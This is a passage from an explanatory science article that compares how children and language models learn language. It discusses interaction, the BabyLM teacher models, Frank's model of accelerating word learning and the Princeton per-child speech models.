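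The framework that Rowland and her colleagues published in 2025 combines these ideas. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, children learn quickly more because of how they learn than because of how much information they receive. As they learn to crawl and point, they create new opportunities to learn. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast children with machines. A toddler with a new toy can experiment, copy another child, follow instructions or just think about it, and she switches between these herself. Engineers choose a model's data and training method, and the model learns essentially nothing after release.

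Both proposals are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how many fewer words a child would need as a result. Blind children are again a reason for caution. They cannot follow a gaze, and they are late to develop joint attention, in which two people knowingly attend to the same thing. *A Role for Visual Memory in Vocabulary Development* cites studies that link joint attention to vocabulary in sighted infants. Blind children's delay is also mostly in vocabulary, so shared attention may matter a lot for early words and much less for grammar.

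### A live speaker and a recording

The most striking evidence that interaction matters comes from an experiment by Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003). Nine-month-old American infants attended 12 laboratory sessions over about a month, and in each one a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with them for about 25 minutes. Afterwards they could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English does not distinguish, about as well as infants in Taiwan could. Infants who had spent the sessions with English speakers could not. Other infants got the same Mandarin material on video or as sound alone, and they showed no measurable learning.

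Unlike the video, the live speakers could make eye contact, hold out a toy and wait for a reaction. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues studied the role of this responsiveness by teaching toddlers new verbs. The toddlers learned from a person on a live video call, who could respond to them, but not from a recording of someone's call with another child. They could therefore learn through a screen when the person on it responded to them.

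Interaction would not necessarily help a language model. The infants who watched the video heard the Mandarin but did not learn from it, whereas training adjusts a model on every token. If interaction helps infants mainly by getting them to pay attention, it cannot explain why models need more words. It could explain part of the gap only if it also changes the information a learner gets, for instance by supplying the right word at the right moment or correcting a mistake.

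### Giving models a teacher

BabyLM tried this in 2025 with a new interaction track, in which a small model could learn from a larger one, a Llama model from Meta, within the usual limit of 100 million words. The organisers' version resembles what Clark saw parents do. The small model continued a passage, the larger model rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical and coherent, and training then favoured the corrected version over the original. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and the larger model scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity.

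The winner scored 37.6 overall, the organisers' version 37.3, and the plain GPT-2, with no teacher, 36.2. The small gain came entirely from the measures of human-likeness. On the language tasks, the winner scored 54.4 and the GPT-2 55.4. GPT-BERT, also trained without a teacher, reached 43.5 overall, so a better design and training task raised the score several times as much as a teacher did. Charpentier and colleagues accept that interaction is not yet as effective as training on natural text.

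Results from ten models by four teams are limited evidence. The teacher models marked the pupil models' work, with no shared scene to talk about and no goal for the pupil to pursue. Meta had trained the teachers on trillions of tokens, an advantage no parent has, yet their help made little difference.

Frank saw a hint of the value of interaction in how developers finish training their chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of a model's answers training should make more likely (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). The method can have large effects. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

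But that smaller model had already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens before anyone rated its answers. The ratings taught it which of the answers it could already produce people preferred. A child gets responses while she is still learning to talk. The feedback a model gets also doesn't have to come from a person. A computer can check a program or a proof, and training uses the result in much the same way. These results are therefore good evidence that feedback improves a fluent model, but very weak evidence that conversation is how children become fluent on so few words.

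### Children whom adults rarely address

Children evidently do not need large amounts of talk aimed at them to learn language. Tseltal children get little conversation, but Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson found in 2020 that these children babble, say their first words and begin combining words at about the same ages as children in Western countries.

Conversation may still help children learn words faster. Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald (2013) recorded Spanish-speaking families in the United States and found that 19-month-olds who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies at 24 months. The amount of speech they overheard showed no such link. The study was small and found only a correlation, but it fits with the Tseltal findings if speech addressed to toddlers mainly affects how quickly they learn words.

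Unlike a language model, Tseltal children spend their days among people whose work and errands they can watch, and the talk they overhear is often about those things. Vong and Lake point out that in experiments on overhearing, children often learned a new word only if it related to what they could see.

In 1981, Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues described a boy whose experience is a closer human parallel to learning from text alone. His parents were deaf and seldom signed to him, and he got most of his English from television. Although he had heard a great deal of English by the time he was nearly four, and knew plenty of words, he put them together in ways that were not English. His grammar improved within months once an adult began visiting regularly to talk with him. This is a single case, and the boy had missed out on conversation in any language, so television itself may not have been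 the problem.

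## Do children get more out of each word than models do?

Frank argues in his August 2026 paper on word learning that children learn more from each word they hear as they get older. In his examples, a one-year-old may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may use it the next day. If he is right, a word count understates how much an older child can learn from what she hears, which could partly explain why she needs so few words.

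### Words as buckets

Some psychologists picture each word as a bucket. Every time a child hears the word a drop falls in, and once the bucket is full she knows the word. Frank's question is whether the drops stay the same size. In his model each child has an ability, θ, and each word has a difficulty, δ. The odds that the child produces the word are e^(θ − δ), so she has an even chance when her ability equals the word's difficulty. Ability grows with age:

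θ = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log(365)

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is her baseline efficiency, and 365 is the number of hours she is awake each month. Only the κ (kappa) term changes with age, and it makes the odds grow in proportion to t^κ. When κ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles her odds of producing a word. She has also heard about twice as much by then, so what she hears counts the same at any age. When κ is 10.6, doubling her age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6, or about 1,550, so what she hears later counts for much more.

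Suppose a child has a 10% chance of producing a certain word at 18 months. The formula gives these chances later on:

| Age | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% |
| 24 months | 13% | 70% |
| 36 months | 18% | 99% |

Frank fitted the model to data from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Their parents had each filled in the MacArthur-Bates inventory (CDI), a checklist of words the child knows, at least three times. Three of the five datasets were in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and in the fitted model κ was above 1 for 99.5% of children. When Frank forced κ to be 1, the model predicted that children would not produce some of these toddler words until age 21.

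### GPT-2 on the same scale

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. He measured the model's surprisal at each of 609 checklist words. Surprisal is high when the model gives a word a low probability in context. It fell along an S-shaped curve during training, and the steepness of that curve can be put in the same units as κ. The median steepness was 1.16, compared with medians between 6 and 10 for the same kind of curve fitted to the share of children who did not yet say each word.

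GPT-2 had trained on the same data 20 times, which might have hidden some acceleration. Frank therefore trained 180 more models on different amounts of text, from half a million words to the full 24 million, and again found no acceleration. Four model designs from an earlier study, trained on books and Wikipedia, gave similar results.

For the models overall, each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether they started with one million words or ten million. The share that children removed grew with age, though Frank notes that some of this growth happens automatically as a child nears the top of the checklist.

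### Why children might speed up

In four sets of home recordings, the number of words children heard per hour hardly changed between 8 and 36 months, so more talk is not the explanation. Frank also doubts that parents adjust their speech closely enough to a child's level to account for it.

Frank thinks it more likely that the children change. Their memory improves, and they get faster at recognising words, so they have more time to work out the rest of the sentence. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, published in July 2026, Frank, Marchman and colleagues combined data from many experiments and found that children become faster, more accurate and more consistent at recognising words from infancy to age five, and that recognition is closely tied to vocabulary. This fits Frank's explanation, but it does not establish which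 comes first, because knowing more words may make a child faster at recognising them.

Children also learn ways of learning words. A toddler who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess that the new word means the other object. She can also use grammar, since "he's blicking the ball" tells her that blicking is something done to a ball. She may also have noticed that objects with the same name usually share a shape rather than a colour. Each of these makes the next word easier to learn. But in 2009 Chris Mitchell and Bob McMurray simulated children whose known words helped them learn new ones, and found that this help changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself make it accelerate.

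A model can acquire a similar ability if it is trained for it. In 2025 Wentao Wang and colleagues trained small models to use a new word correctly after a few example sentences, repeating this with many words. With no more child-directed speech than a child might hear, the models became about as good at this as a large language model trained on far more text. GPT-2's limitations may therefore come from ordinary next-word training rather than from neural networks in general.

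### How much depends on the formula

Frank's evidence comes from a statistical fit, not an experiment that changed how children learn. He also relied on parents' reports of what their children say, which partly measure how well a child can talk. A toddler who already understands dozens of words may start saying many of them in the same month because she can now pronounce them, and in the reports this would look like a burst of learning.

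The size of κ also depends on when learning is assumed to start. The formula includes experience from birth, but newborns probably learn few words. If useful listening began at nine months, a child's experience would grow by two thirds between 18 and 24 months instead of one third, and a κ of 10.6 over that period would shrink to about 6, which is still far above 1.

A bigger problem is that a real bucket would not fill the way the formula assumes when κ is 1. Suppose a child learns a word after 35 useful hearings, which arrive at random and all count equally. At the age when children have had 35 on average, about half know the word. When the average reaches 50, nearly all do. That curve is about as steep as one with a κ of 10.6, even though later hearings count no more than earlier ones. So a steep curve could come from acceleration or just from words that need many hearings. The same problem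 affects the comparison with GPT-2, because the model's surprisal falls gradually, while a parent marks a word as either known or not.

Frank's second piece of evidence avoids this objection. Children need fewer hearings for the words they learn later, and this holds separately for nouns, verbs and function words such as "the". That pattern would not appear if children learned the same amount from every hearing and all the words were about equally hard to learn. But the words may not be equally hard, because the checklist contains words that toddlers tend to know. It includes rare words only if children can learn them from few hearings, and leaves out those that need many, which children learn when they are older.

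Children probably do learn words faster as they get older, as the ibex example suggests, but how much faster is very uncertain. Directly testing how many times children of different ages need to hear an invented word before they learn it would give better evidence than the steepness of checklist curves.

### A model for every child

Uri Hasson's laboratory at Princeton University tried to build a model that learns words at the pace of one particular child. The First 1,000 Days project put 4 to 14 cameras and microphones in each of 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day. Raviv and colleagues collected about 1.18 million hours of recordings of 17 infants this way. Families could have any recording deleted, and the children will have the same right when they turn 18.

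The modelling study used eight of the children. Raviv and colleagues posted it as a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* published it that autumn, as Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in *A neural network trained on audio of a thousand days in infants' language environment*, written for the Russian magazine N + 1. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model for each child. Each model started with random settings and trained only on the 6 to 27 million words spoken around that child, in the order they were spoken.

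The model's encoder cuts speech audio into 20-millisecond slices and sorts them into 512 categories, which it learns by predicting the categories of stretches hidden during training. A predictor then learns which category comes next. The researchers count a word as learned once the predictor has confidently predicted its sounds 15 times in speech it has not yet trained on.

Every simulated day ends with replay, a stand-in for what the brain may do in sleep. The training program draws a sample of speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, equal in length to that day's speech. The model then goes over this sample at least 24 times.

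The researchers first modelled a girl they call Coral. By about 15 months of simulated time, her model's categories distinguished 38 of the 39 English speech sounds, all but the rare one in the middle of "measure". The model's vocabulary grew at close to the rate her parents reported for the words she understood, and by 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 checklist words. Across all eight children, the models reached vocabulary milestones on average within 22 days of the age given by the curve fitted to each child's checklists.

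### Less speech and less replay

A model trained on 70% of Coral's recordings learned about 90% as many checklist words as one trained on the full set. With 30% of the recordings, the model learned only 80 of the 649 words, and with 10% it learned none.

Raviv and colleagues take this as evidence that children need dense experience, but the result may reflect the model more than it reflects children. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, and 30% of that is around 250,000 a month, a little under half the rate Frank used. Children in quiet homes hear no more than that, and a two-year-old in such a home would normally understand far more than 80 of these words.

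Replay mattered just as much. Coral's model learned almost nothing from a single pass through the speech and still struggled after five. Between 25 and 30 passes were enough, and more hardly helped. Sleep research gives some reason to think that something like this happens in infants. Manuela Friedrich and colleagues found in 2015 that babies who napped after learning new words could apply them to new examples, while babies who stayed awake could not.

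But nobody has found that babies go over a day's speech 25 times. By 14 months the model gets eight hours of speech a day, so 24 repetitions after the first hearing come to 192 hours. A toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay speech all night at 16 times its normal speed. Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson did report in 2002 that the brains of sleeping rats replay a run along a track even faster, at about 20 times the original speed, but remembering a run is very different from remembering eight hours of conversation.

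Alternatively, the model may have needed more training rather than replay itself. A neural network learns through small adjustments, and with one pass instead of 25 it makes only a twenty-fifth as many. The encoder alone needs about 100,000 adjustments to stabilize. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model a single pass but adjusting it 25 times as often.

### Do the two studies conflict?

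Frank found no acceleration in models, while the Princeton models followed children's growth curves closely. Neither study tests the other's claim, but comparing their methods suggests both results can be right.

The Princeton researchers largely built the speeding-up into training. They raised the predictor's learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the model, from a low start along an S-shaped curve, timed to the age at which that particular child knew about half the checklist words. They also used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model made adjustments, and chose the number of replays that best matched her progress. Two points on each child's curve were therefore used to set up the model that was supposed to reproduce it. The amount of speech per day also rose, from two hours to eight by the age of 14 months. Frank's GPT-2 was trained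 without any of this, and its learning rate only went down.

This makes the 22-day average much less impressive as a prediction. The steepness of each child's curve, which the researchers did not set directly, only partly matched. The models started late and then learned faster than the children. A better test would choose the settings using some of the children, then predict the other children's vocabularies from their recordings alone.

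The studies also measure different things. Frank used words that children say and a gradual change in GPT-2's predictions. The Princeton study used words that children understand and a threshold of 15 correct predictions. That threshold can make the curve for a word steep even if the model learns no more from later occurrences of the word than from earlier ones. Raviv and colleagues report that their results held when they varied the threshold. But no model could pass this test on "ibex" after only a handful of occurrences, so the test cannot detect the kind of learning that Frank's theory is meant to explain.

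Predicting a sequence of sounds also doesn't require understanding it. Someone who has often heard a song in a foreign language can predict the next syllable without knowing what any of the words mean. Coral's parents reported words that she understood, but her model had no exposure to actual balls or cups. Headcam models do link words to objects, though far less reliably than children do.

The input was also easier than a child's. The home recordings were full of noise and echoes, so the researchers transcribed them and had software read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, one of them modelled on the child's mother. This removed the background noise and most of the natural variation between speakers, but it also removed the original intonation, which may help real infants.

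The Princeton study shows that a model with no built-in knowledge of English can find most of the language's speech sounds, and many recurring words, in what one child hears. It does not explain why a child's learning would speed up when no one raises her learning rate.

### Counting repetition and self-talk

If children go over what they have heard, each word should arguably count more than once. The same argument applies to the language they produce. Frank included children's own utterances in GPT-2's training text partly because children hear themselves speak, and older children and adults also talk silently to themselves.

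A generous calculation shows how much this could change the comparison between the well-read 20-year-old from Frank's 2023 estimates and Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It assumes either that she replays everything 25 times or that she has talked to herself at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day since birth, though the second is impossible.

| What counts as her input | Total words | Llama 3.1's tokens per word of hers |
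|---|---|---|
| Everything heard and read, once | 400 million | 37,500 |
| The same, plus constant inner speech | 1.45 billion | 10,300 |
| Everything heard and read, 25 times | 10 billion | 1,500 |
| 25 times, plus constant inner speech | 11 billion | 1,360 |

Even on these assumptions, the model gets more than a thousand times as much language as the child. Replay accounts for about 1.4 orders of magnitude of the gap, and constant inner speech for about half of one. To match Llama 3.1 with inner speech alone, she would need to think roughly 36,000 words every waking second.

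Repetition also adds no new words or constructions, though 25 passes over a sentence can help a learner get more out of it. The first row of the table is therefore still the right measure of how much language someone has to encounter. The other rows measure how much processing a learner does, and a model's repetitions and self-generated text count towards that too. With 20 passes over 24 million words, Frank's GPT-2 processed 480 million words. A three-year-old who had heard 20 million words and replayed them all 25 times would have processed about 500 million. GPT-2 showed no acceleration despite processing nearly as many words, so repetition alone is unlikely to be what makes children speed up.
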